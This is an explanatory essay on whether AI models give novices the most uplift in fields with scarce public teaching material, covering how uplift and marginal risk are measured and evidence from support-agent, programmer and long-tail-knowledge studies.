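# Why AI uplift may concentrate in fields with scarce public expertise

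## Uplift, marginal risk and scarce expertise

The scarcity hypothesis is the claim that AI models improve people's abilities most in fields where public teaching material (tutorials, videos, forums, textbooks) is scarce. If it is right, the risk a model adds in any field depends on how much people could already learn about that field without AI.

The hypothesis belongs to the study of misuse, the part of AI safety concerned with people who would use a model to do harm. Much of that work looks at dual-use fields such as biology, chemistry and computer security, where the same knowledge is as useful to an attacker as it is to medicine or industry. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now answer specialist questions in all of these fields. A company about to release a model wants to know whether the model would let a novice, meaning someone with little or no training in the field,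 do something dangerous that they could not have done before. Novices already had libraries and search engines, so a model that only repeats an encyclopaedia article adds very little.

### Measuring what a model adds

Uplift is the change in what a person achieves with AI compared with what the same kind of person achieves without it. Where a task simply succeeds or fails, the definition is a subtraction:

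uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with the baseline

The baseline is what a person can achieve with the non-AI resources available, usually the internet alone. To estimate both the baseline and performance with AI, researchers use randomised controlled trials, as in medicine. They recruit similar people, randomly assign each to a group that may use AI or to an internet-only group, give everyone the same task and compare the results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes one such trial, run with the research group Active Site. In it, 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic tasks in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle physical biological or chemical material. Experts had disagreed sharply about what novices could do in a lab with only the internet for guidance, and METR counts the new baseline measurement as one of two reasons the trial was worth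 running.

There are other ways to compare two success rates besides subtracting one from the other, and the choice matters a good deal for the scarcity hypothesis. Two invented tasks illustrate this.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake a good sourdough loaf | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 |
| Tune a harpsichord by ear | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

AI helps the bakers more if we compare the difference in success rates, but it helps the harpsichord tuners nearly four times as much if we compare the ratio. If a thousand people try each task, AI yields 200 extra loaves and only 80 extra harpsichords in tune, but the number of people who can tune one rises fivefold, from 20 to 100.

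A high baseline limits the ratio. Nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the ratio for sourdough can never pass 1.7, while the ratio for harpsichords could in principle reach 50. Badly taught fields tend to have low baselines, so a comparison of ratios will be biased towards the scarcity hypothesis from the start. The difference in success rates also has more room to grow for harpsichords (98 percentage points, against 40 for sourdough), but if a task is so hard that nobody in either group finishes it, the difference is zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, lists such ceiling and floor effects among the things that can spoil a result.

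Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nevertheless recommend the ratio as the main measure. It has no units, so readers can compare a score on one test with a completion rate on another, and laypeople easily understand "five times better". When the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a useful warning that the model has enabled someone to do a task they couldn't do before. But small trials easily produce zeros. If none of ten people in an internet-only group succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as one in four, and a single success in the AI group would make the ratio infinite. Many published ratios also compare marks on written plans, so they depend partly on where the marking scheme sets its zero. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public evaluations, the ratios range from 0.94 (the AI users did slightly worse)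 to 2.5, and four of the nine entries lack the data for a ratio.

Organizations define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND, a policy research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses it, has meant the improvement from one version of a model to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI enables an untrained person to perform a complex technical task competently. By that standard, someone who improves but still can't do the task competently has had no real uplift. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer because it implies that AI always helps. Some of these trials find that AI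 leaves people no better off, and uplift measured as the difference between performance with and without AI can be zero or negative.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and the choice of comparison group came up again and again. Some studies allow that group a basic web search; others add human experts or specialised software. The same model, tested on the same people, will show a smaller uplift against the richer comparison. One interviewee put it as "always relative to something", and gave the example of coding assistants, which arrived among programmers who already had autocomplete. (The reference point also moves over time, as AI finds its way into everyday tools.)

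Uplift also depends on the user. METR reports that 40% of participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image to the AI, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped it find the fault. A trial therefore measures a model together with its users' skill. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

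Another complication is when people start using the model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, distinguish "generative" uplift, where people draft a plan with the model from the start, from "revisionist" uplift, where they draft a plan without the model and then use the model to improve it. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They measure revisionist uplift by comparing the same people's plans on two successive days. No group spent the second day revising without AI, so part of any gain may come from the extra day.

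### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing resources already make possible. The idea became prominent in the dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training and runs on) anyone can download. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall them or monitor how people use the copies. Some researchers feared that open release would give anyone access to dangerous knowledge, while others valued it for science and competition. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others asked both camps to compare the risk of open models with that of closed models or older technologies.

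In a longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this advice into six steps. The analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that these studies might be sound within their scope but did not, on their own, show that open models had raised the risk.

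In one of their examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long had tools for that and defenders could use the new ones too. In another, faked intimate images of real people, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but the new models let people with no particular skill produce them. So a model may add to an old harm, even one with plentiful public instructions, by removing the need for skill.

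Many early safety exercises could not have detected marginal risk because they had no comparison group. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get harmful material out of a model. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises usually end as soon as the material appears, and that the reports rarely cover what the same people could have done with a search engine. Knowing only that 80% of AI users baked a good loaf, for example, would not show whether the model had added 20 points, 80 or none. Kapoor and colleagues criticize a biosecurity study by Gopal and colleagues (2023) for offering no comparison with information already on the internet, and Gupta and colleagues make the same criticism of a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues (2023), in which non-scientists drew dual-use information from chatbots. Such exercises can show that a model is able to produce something,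 but measuring marginal risk also requires a group with only internet access. Two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, made that comparison.

Uplift and marginal risk are related, and people sometimes use the terms interchangeably, but a large uplift need not mean a large marginal risk. For example, a model that made everyone an expert piano tuner would provide a large uplift without endangering anyone. Marginal risk also depends on how many people would attempt the task, how much harm a success would do and what defences are in place.

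### Why public expertise can be scarce

"Scarce expertise" covers at least four different situations, and a model might help in one and be useless in another.

Some knowledge is kept secret from outsiders, such as a company's recipe for a ceramic glaze or a classified government design.

Other knowledge is public but scattered across specialist papers, old patents and conference proceedings. These sources use the vocabulary of several disciplines, and nobody has put the pieces together for a beginner. A person restoring a rare kind of early photograph might need a chemistry paper, a museum's report and a manufacturer's catalogue from a century ago, and would first have to know that all three exist.

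Practitioners also know things they seldom write down, though they could explain them if asked. They have little reason to do so, because journals favor results and describing failures does little for a career. Uplift research is an example. Paskov and colleagues chose to interview practitioners because published studies tend to leave out compromises and failures. One interviewee complained that developers' published reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. A field can also lack public expertise for more than one reason. In uplift research, secrecy adds to the problem, since three of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

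Finally, some expertise is physical skill that comes from practice. A glassblower can describe how the glass should feel just before it sags, but an apprentice who has heard the description will still ruin many pieces while learning to recognise that feeling. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to write down or that people rarely write down. Gupta and colleagues conflate two of these situations when they explain their concern that a language model might reduce the skill or tacit knowledge a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information" into a plan. Finding scattered papers is very different from replacing practised judgement, and evidence that a model does one is only weak evidence that it does the other.

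The case of scattered knowledge depends on a further distinction between teaching material and the written record. Teaching material is whatever people have made for learners. The written record is everything published on a subject, including research papers, patents and tables of data that a learner could hardly use. Subjects often have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, juggling has many videos but a small research literature, while the chemistry of some historical pigment may have many journal articles but no beginner's guide. A novice with a search engine relies mostly on teaching material, whereas an expert can use the whole record.

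This distinction has already become a legal question, whether or not lawmakers intended it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, has an exclusion in its definition of "catastrophic risk". According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the exclusion covers information a model outputs if the public can find it elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". New York's RAISE Act has the same definition, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Both laws therefore use publicly available information as a baseline. But suppose a model takes the pieces of a method from forty papers and turns them into one clear lesson. Although each fact was already public, it is much less clear whether the lesson was public in a substantially similar form, and the phrase alone does not settle it.

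### How a model comes to know things

A language model gets most of its knowledge from training text. By learning to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, it stores a compressed and imperfect version of much of the content. The text includes teaching material and much of the rest of the written record, though the mixture varies and developers sometimes remove hazardous subjects. Many models can also search the web and read the pages they find, and they do this faster than a user would and get through dense papers more easily. They can combine facts from training text and web pages, or work out a step that no source spells out. The result may be correct, or it may be a fluent mistake that a novice cannot detect.

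All three routes start from recorded information. A model can therefore learn secret knowledge only through leaks and inference, and manual skills only through other people's descriptions of them.

### Three views of where AI helps most

The scarcity hypothesis holds that a model helps novices most in fields where teaching material is scarce, because a search engine alone gives them little to go on. A rival view holds that a model has learned little in these fields because little has been written about them, so its advice is worse where novices need it. Others think information matters less than either view implies, because the real obstacles are skill, equipment and materials, and even a perfect tutor would raise the success rate only slightly.

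Three accounts of AI uplift predict different patterns across fields ranked from best taught to worst taught. If the scarcity hypothesis holds, uplift rises towards the worst-taught fields. If help depends on the written record, uplift falls wherever the record runs out, which may be well beyond the point where tutorials stop. If skill and materials matter most, uplift is low in nearly every field. A field with a deep record and no tutorials could show a large uplift on either of the first two accounts, which would then disagree only about fields that are taught even less well.

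Whether AI uplift concentrates in fields with scarce public expertise therefore depends largely on how well a model can teach a subject that nobody has written a lesson on, and on whether the model's accuracy or the novice's web search fails sooner as public information becomes scarcer. People who emphasize skill and materials would instead start by asking what stopped the novices who failed using the internet alone.

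## The case that AI helps most where teaching material is thin

The scarcity hypothesis is strongest for subjects that have little teaching material but are reasonably well documented in papers and manuals. Beginners with only a search engine get stuck because they can't follow these documents on their own. A model can often explain the documents to them, which may help them keep learning.

AI helps most in a field only if the teaching material is too thin for a beginner to learn from alone and the written record is still good enough for the model to be useful.

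### What a model can do in place of a lesson

Suppose someone inherits a broken hurdy-gurdy, a stringed instrument played by cranking a wheel against the strings. Suppose also that nobody has made a beginner's guide to repairing one.

Finding the right sources is hard. Search engines work best for people who already know the words to search for, and a beginner who types "hurdy-gurdy sounds scratchy" may get little except concert videos. The useful paragraph might be in a museum's conservation report that discusses rosin and never mentions scratchiness. A model can work out the technical terms from the symptom, run searches the beginner would not have thought of, and combine what it finds. It could do the same for a baker, but the people who wrote the baking tutorials have already gathered that information.

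A beginner who finds specialist sources still has to understand them. Specialists write for each other and leave out what any colleague would know. French hurdy-gurdy makers call the small bridge that produces the instrument's buzz the *chien*, or dog, and a beginner with a dictionary could spend an afternoon working out what the word refers to. A model can translate the French, explain the jargon, and give a simpler explanation if the first one doesn't help.

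Even a good explanation leaves questions. In a popular subject, most of them have already been answered online, because thousands of people have had the same problem with, say, a sourdough starter, and some of them posted about it. Probably nobody has ever posted a question about the fourth paragraph of the museum's report, but a model will answer one. That answer helps the instrument repairer more than a similar answer would help the baker, who could have found it by searching.

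Mentors and people on forums also respond to a learner's own attempts. For example, they might look at a photo of a failed loaf and ask how hot the oven was. Where a subject has no forum, a model can do some of this, but it has only what the learner reports, and learners often don't know what to mention. A mentor in the room would notice the fault without being told.

All of this help depends on the model having learned the subject in training or being able to look it up, and models tend to be least reliable on facts that appear in few texts.

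### Why the gain should peak in the middle

The figures in this table are invented. They give the share of beginners who succeed at a task with the internet alone, and the share who succeed when they can also use a model.

| Task (invented figures) | Internet alone | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Share of failures that AI prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a loaf | 70% | 78% | 8 points | 1.1 | 27% |
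| Repairing a rare instrument | 10% | 45% | 35 points | 4.5 | 39% |
| A craft that one workshop never wrote down | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.0 | 2% |

The bakers have little to gain because most of them already learn the skill from free lessons. The instrument repairers gain a lot because a record of their craft exists, but they can't use it without help. The model barely helps the workshop, whose craft isn't written down, because it can draw only on general knowledge of similar crafts. The repairers rank first on every measure, including the last column, which adjusts for how little room the bakers had to improve.

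If we rank subjects from best taught to worst taught, success rates with and without AI both fall as teaching gets worse. The unaided rate falls first, because tutorials run out before journals and manuals do, so the gap between the two rates widens. In subjects where journals and manuals are scarce too, the rate with AI falls faster than the unaided rate, which is already low, and the gap narrows. The gap is largest where the two rates are falling equally fast.

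AI uplift could keep growing all the way to the worst-taught subjects only if models stayed competent with nothing to read. A model that could reason across gaps in the written record would shift the peak in uplift towards subjects with less teaching material. But in subjects with the least material, it would still be guessing at things craftsmen know only from practice.

The ratio can be highest in a different field. If only 0.2% of beginners could learn the workshop's craft unaided, instead of 2%, and the rate with AI stayed at 4%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 20. The craft would then have a higher ratio than the instrument, although fewer than four extra people in a hundred would have learned it.

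The defensible hypothesis is that AI uplift should be largest in fields with little teaching material but an adequate written record. This is more plausible than the simple claim that uplift grows as teaching material gets scarcer, but it is also easier to abuse. A supporter can explain a large uplift by calling the scarcity moderate, or a small one by calling the field too well taught or too obscure. To prevent this, researchers would have to rate the teaching material and the written record for each task before seeing any results.

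### Support agents and rare problems

The most detailed evidence for a peak in the middle comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses that had trouble with things such as payroll, taxes and bank transfers. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

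The company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its developers had trained it further on past customer chats, labeled with whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's internal documentation, and the agent could ignore it. It gave no output on topics where it had too little training data.

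Agents got access to the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because each needed a three-hour training session and only two people ran the sessions. Managers tried to send members of the same team to different ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment, comparing the change in an agent's performance after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because managers chose who went first, and the agents who eventually got the assistant had already been somewhat faster. The researchers adjusted for stable differences between agents. A pilot that randomly assigned about 50 people gave similar results, although the researchers had no record of who was in its control group and had to compare the AI users with everyone else.

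The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with over a year of experience showed no gain. When the researchers ranked agents by skill, the bottom fifth improved by 36%, while the top fifth didn't measurably improve and their customers were, if anything, slightly less satisfied. Agents who had the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents who had worked without it for more than six months.

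The scarcity hypothesis implies that AI helps people who know less, but so do several other theories, so it matters more which problems the assistant helped with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had another language model sort the chats by topic, then compared common topics with rare ones. Two topics, payroll/taxes and account access, made up half of all chats, and the assistant cut chat time on them by about 10%. It cut chat time by 14% on moderately rare topics, those between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity, and by 11% on the rarest topics, which made up the last tenth of chats.

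Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this in the same way as the table of invented tasks. Even a new agent can reset a password, so a good suggestion saves little time. An individual agent may have handled a moderately rare problem only once or twice, but the assistant was trained on chats from a great many agents, which probably included many examples of it. For the rarest problems, the assistant also had few examples to learn from. An older abstract of the paper, on the website of Brynjolfsson's research lab at Stanford, describes the gains as largest for "relatively rare problems", whereas the published version uses "moderately rare". The older wording would fit the view that rarer problems always bring larger gains, but the figures don't support that view.

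The peak is low, since the three figures lie within about four percentage points of each other. Some of the drop for the rarest problems may occur because the assistant gives no suggestions on thinly covered topics. A general chatbot will usually answer even when it knows little about the subject, so its help with very rare problems could fall further and even turn into harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a trial by Dell'Acqua and others in which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, improved management consultants' work on some tasks but could worsen it on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

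Another comparison separates the effect of an agent's own experience from the effect of what the model has learned. It holds a topic's overall frequency fixed, and with it (roughly) how much the model had learned about the topic, and varies only how often the individual agent had dealt with it. Chat time fell by 15% on the topics an agent had met least and by 10% on those the agent had met most, with no dip in the benefit at the unfamiliar end. So when the model has learned the same amount about a topic, it helps people more the less they know. The benefit dips only in the comparison where the model has also learned less about the unfamiliar topics.

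There are also signs that the assistant taught agents as a mentor would. Before it was introduced, agents had a brief weekly coaching session, in which managers often pointed out a bad number without explaining how to improve it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how agents performed when the assistant broke down for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced, while those who had used it for only one month were barely faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, but they suggest that some agents retained what they had learned from the assistant.

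### Who gains at Alibaba

An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had a stronger design, though it didn't look at rare topics. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, mostly for returns, refunds and late deliveries. Agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster and got slightly better customer ratings. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change.

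Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths according to their earlier customer ratings:

| Agents, by earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 |

The rating column fits the idea that AI helps the least able agents most, but the speed column doesn't, because middling agents gain the most speed. Low use can't explain the weakest agents' smaller speed gain, since they used the suggestions in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the strongest agents. Perhaps an agent needs some competence to recognise a good diagnosis and act on it. If so, that is a problem for the scarcity hypothesis, which usually assumes that the people who know least have the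 most to gain.

The speed column compares people of different skill doing much the same job, while the moderate-scarcity hypothesis is about subjects with different amounts of public information. The peak in that column is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis.

The number of returning customers did not change. Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer, and the assistant did not let agents offer anything more. It made conversations quicker and more pleasant, but better information could not remove an obstacle created by a refund rule.

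### Programmers who know their own code

METR tested experts rather than novices. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. Web search was available either way, so the trial compared AI with something close to the internet-only baseline. Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

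Before starting a task, programmers rated how experienced they were with that kind of work and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew well and where they expected to need little reference material, as the scarcity hypothesis would predict. Their comments fit this pattern. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code) for the first time and estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that for someone who maintains a very specialised part of a project, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me", referring to the setting in which the AI edits files by itself.

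Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, which may overstate its strength. They collected the ratings for only the second half of the tasks. They also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and warn that the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

The trial also involved unwritten knowledge, similar to the workshop's craft. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code, and their maintainers knew a lot that wasn't documented, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it. The AI lacked this knowledge, and programmers often blamed its worse suggestions on that. So AI was most useful when the programmer lacked knowledge that others had written down, and it did badly when the work depended on things only the programmer knew.

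These results come from early-2025 models and are out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the original trial now took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges are wide, from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, and both include no effect.

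METR thinks the true speed-up is probably bigger, because many people no longer want to work without AI. Some programmers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. If the withheld tasks were mostly unfamiliar ones, the study missed the cases that matter most to the scarcity hypothesis. The new recruits had a smaller estimated gain than the returning programmers, even though some of them worked on smaller, newer projects, where AI might be expected to help more. But the estimates are so uncertain that this is weak evidence.

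One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent up to eight hours making a model-training script run faster. Participants using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares two models but doesn't estimate uplift over the internet alone.

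One older result suggests the opposite. Becker and colleagues cite a trial by Peng and others in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server in JavaScript. Few programming tasks are better taught, and Becker and colleagues think this one probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. The model could probably write the program itself, which saved users time without requiring them to learn anything. When the model does the work, it may well save the most time in fields with the most written material. This is a real problem for the scarcity hypothesis as a claim about speed, but less of a problem for it as a claim about who can succeed at all, because most programmers could have written the server without AI.

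### From paid work to misuse

The most general finding should carry over to misuse, because a model's help depends on what it knows compared with what the user already knows or can easily find out, whether or not the task involves payroll software. Larger gains for less skilled people are also fairly common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention trials that found them in professional writing, law exams, programming and consulting.

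None of these studies varied the amount of public teaching material, though. The support study counted a topic as rare if few of a single company's customers asked about it. One example was setting up child support deductions from an employee's pay, for which there are probably plenty of public guides. The programmers' ratings of how much they would need to look up are a slightly closer measure, but they suggest only that AI can beat searching through existing documentation. Moving from "unfamiliar to this worker" to "badly taught everywhere" therefore requires an inference, though a reasonable one.

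The studies also measured speed much more than success. The support agents were already solving 82% of problems, and the assistant raised that by 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The figures for rare topics cover only chat time, because the researchers could not see whether individual chats ended in a solution. The main worry about misuse is that someone who would have failed will succeed, and a 14% reduction in the time taken for a job people can already do is weak evidence about that. Time still matters, because a person who would have given up after three months might finish in two. Studies that score novices' answers, such as one by Scale AI and SecureBio on biology tasks, measure success more directly.

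Bad advice also does less harm in an office, where a support agent finds out within a minute or so whether a suggestion has worked and a programmer can run the code. In a slow physical project, a mistake may stay hidden for weeks, and a novice may never work out which piece of advice caused it. A model would need to be more accurate to be equally useful there, which should move the peak in uplift back towards better-documented subjects.

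The length of a project also matters. A support chat deals with one problem, but a larger project involves many, which can make a small improvement matter more or hardly at all. If repairing the hurdy-gurdy takes ten steps that must all go right, and AI raises a beginner's chance at each step from 80% to 90%, the chance of a finished repair rises from 11% to 35%. But if one step depends on know-how that nobody has written down, and beginners get it right 2% of the time with or without AI, the whole repair can't succeed more than 2% of the time, however much AI helps with the other nine steps. A field where expertise looks moderately scarce on average may still contain a step like that, so a single rating for the whole field could mislead.

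Employers want their AI assistants to help, but a public model may refuse a dangerous request. Its developer may also have removed hazardous subjects from its training data, in which case the model lacks information that is available in writing. On the other hand, people planning harm can't easily describe their project to a forum or a mentor, so even in a well-taught field they may lack advice that a hobbyist would get for free. A model that did answer would help them more than it would help the hobbyist. Studies of paid workers can't show which of these effects is larger.

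An employer also cares about the average worker, but the danger from misuse may come from very few people. A 15% average gain among thousands of agents is almost no evidence of whether one person in a thousand can now do something new.

The evidence for the peak comes from an assistant built on GPT-3. Current models contain far more information, and many can search for what they lack. That should move the peak towards subjects with less teaching material, but how far depends on how well the models perform on subjects that hardly anyone has written about.

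## The case that AI knows least where little is written

A language model learns about hurdy-gurdies from the same writing that people do, so if hardly anyone has written about repairing them, the model will learn little about it too. On this view, AI uplift would be smallest in fields with scarce public expertise, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts.

The model's mistakes also do more harm in such subjects because they are harder to check. A baker can compare a chatbot's oven temperature with a dozen recipes, but a beginner who gets wrong advice about the hurdy-gurdy's wheel has no other source to consult. They might ruin an instrument they would otherwise have left alone, in which case the uplift is negative.

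Still, uplift shrinks only where the model's usefulness falls faster than a novice's chances of succeeding without help, so a lot depends on how steeply a model's knowledge drops as writing on a subject gets scarcer.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured that drop for quiz questions. They picked out the main name in each question and in its answer, then counted how many documents in a model's training text mention both. For a question asking in what city the poet Dante was born, the names are Dante and Florence. This method works only for models with public training text, such as BLOOM, whose largest version has 176 billion parameters (weights). Name-recognition software took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

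The count of matching documents is rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, BLOOM clearly did better on questions with more matching documents. It answered about 25% of the questions with around ten and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, so each tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of roughly ten percentage points.

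Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. But when people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents. It hardly changed on questions that had only ever had a few, because the first model mostly got those wrong too. (The second model also had less training overall, which may explain a little of the drop.)

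A developer can't easily fix this by collecting more text. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections, gathered in different ways, and found that questions covered badly in one were usually covered badly in the others.

### Why rare facts don't stick

Researchers call rarely mentioned facts long-tail knowledge, after the shape of a chart that ranks facts by how often they appear, with a few tall bars followed by a long row of short ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the research on how models lose these facts.

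Training slightly adjusts a model's weights with each word the model predicts. A common fact shifts the weights in the same direction thousands of times, while a rare fact shifts them only a few times before adjustments from unrelated text partly undo the change. Models also store many facts in overlapping sets of weights, and the resulting interference degrades rare facts most.

Training can also reward a good generic guess. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in 18th-century France. A model trained on very little text about this person can still predict that text fairly well by guessing "peasant". The same kind of guessing produces a confident wrong answer when a user asks about the person.

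### Newer models

The BLOOM results are four years old, so they need checking against larger and newer models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics without looking anything up. An automatic checker tested whether each reference existed, and another model judged whether it was relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. All but one model tended to do better on topics with more works.

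For 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores, which run from 0 to 1:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + c)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, c is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in the scores. Since 1.48 is about 3.2 times 0.46, a model ten times larger should do as well on a topic that is 10^3.2, or roughly 1,600, times rarer. This suggests that models now know about much rarer topics than they did at the time of BLOOM.

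The gap between common and rare topics remains even in the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some thirty times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic.

That contrast comes from the two ends of the range, however. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.85, and its scores had almost no correlation with how much people had written about each topic. Smith and colleagues think this is because it gets nearly everything right, so its scores vary little. The test is also harder for rare topics, regardless of memory, because there are fewer papers to choose from. A model asked about climate change can pick the ten papers it remembers best out of more than a million, while ten good references on rural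 dropout prevention must come from a few dozen.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models whose training text is public, accuracy rises both with how often a thing appears under any name and with how often the name used in the question appears. A beginner who doesn't know the usual term for a part may therefore get a worse answer than an expert asking about the same part.

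All of these studies test single facts, and Smith and colleagues say nobody knows yet whether their formula extends to instructions for doing something. The studies also measure how much has been written about a subject, not how much of it is teaching material, so a subject with ten thousand research papers and no beginner's guide counts as common.

### Mistakes that look like answers

How easily a novice can spot a mistake depends on the model. The smallest model Smith and colleagues tested gave nine references on political science, and anyone would notice that eight of them were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Better models more often name a real paper and get the year, the journal or a co-author wrong, which a specialist might catch but a novice wouldn't.

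According to a survey by Badhe and colleagues, models asked about rare topics often give a fluent false answer when they should express doubt. Giving them the relevant information doesn't always help. In one study the survey describes, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the patient's relevant symptoms and signs. A patient probably wouldn't recognise the wrong diagnosis, though a doctor might.

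Models are making fewer false claims. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. On the company's own set of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of false claims was 8.3%, down from 23.4% for the previous model, K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Fewer mistakes should mean more uplift in thinly documented subjects, though the remaining mistakes may be the ones a novice is least able to catch.

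### Looking it up

A model that can search doesn't have to remember everything. Kandpal and colleagues gave some of their models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose most on the rare facts, so much that the models now did best on the facts with the fewest documents, as people had. Even a simple search program that fetched three Wikipedia paragraphs removed most of the models' disadvantage on rare facts.

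This reply is strong when somebody has written the answer down clearly at least once. Every question in that test had a Wikipedia passage that answered it. Search helps less when a hurdy-gurdy repairer needs a fact that appears in only one museum report, written in French and missing half of the explanation.

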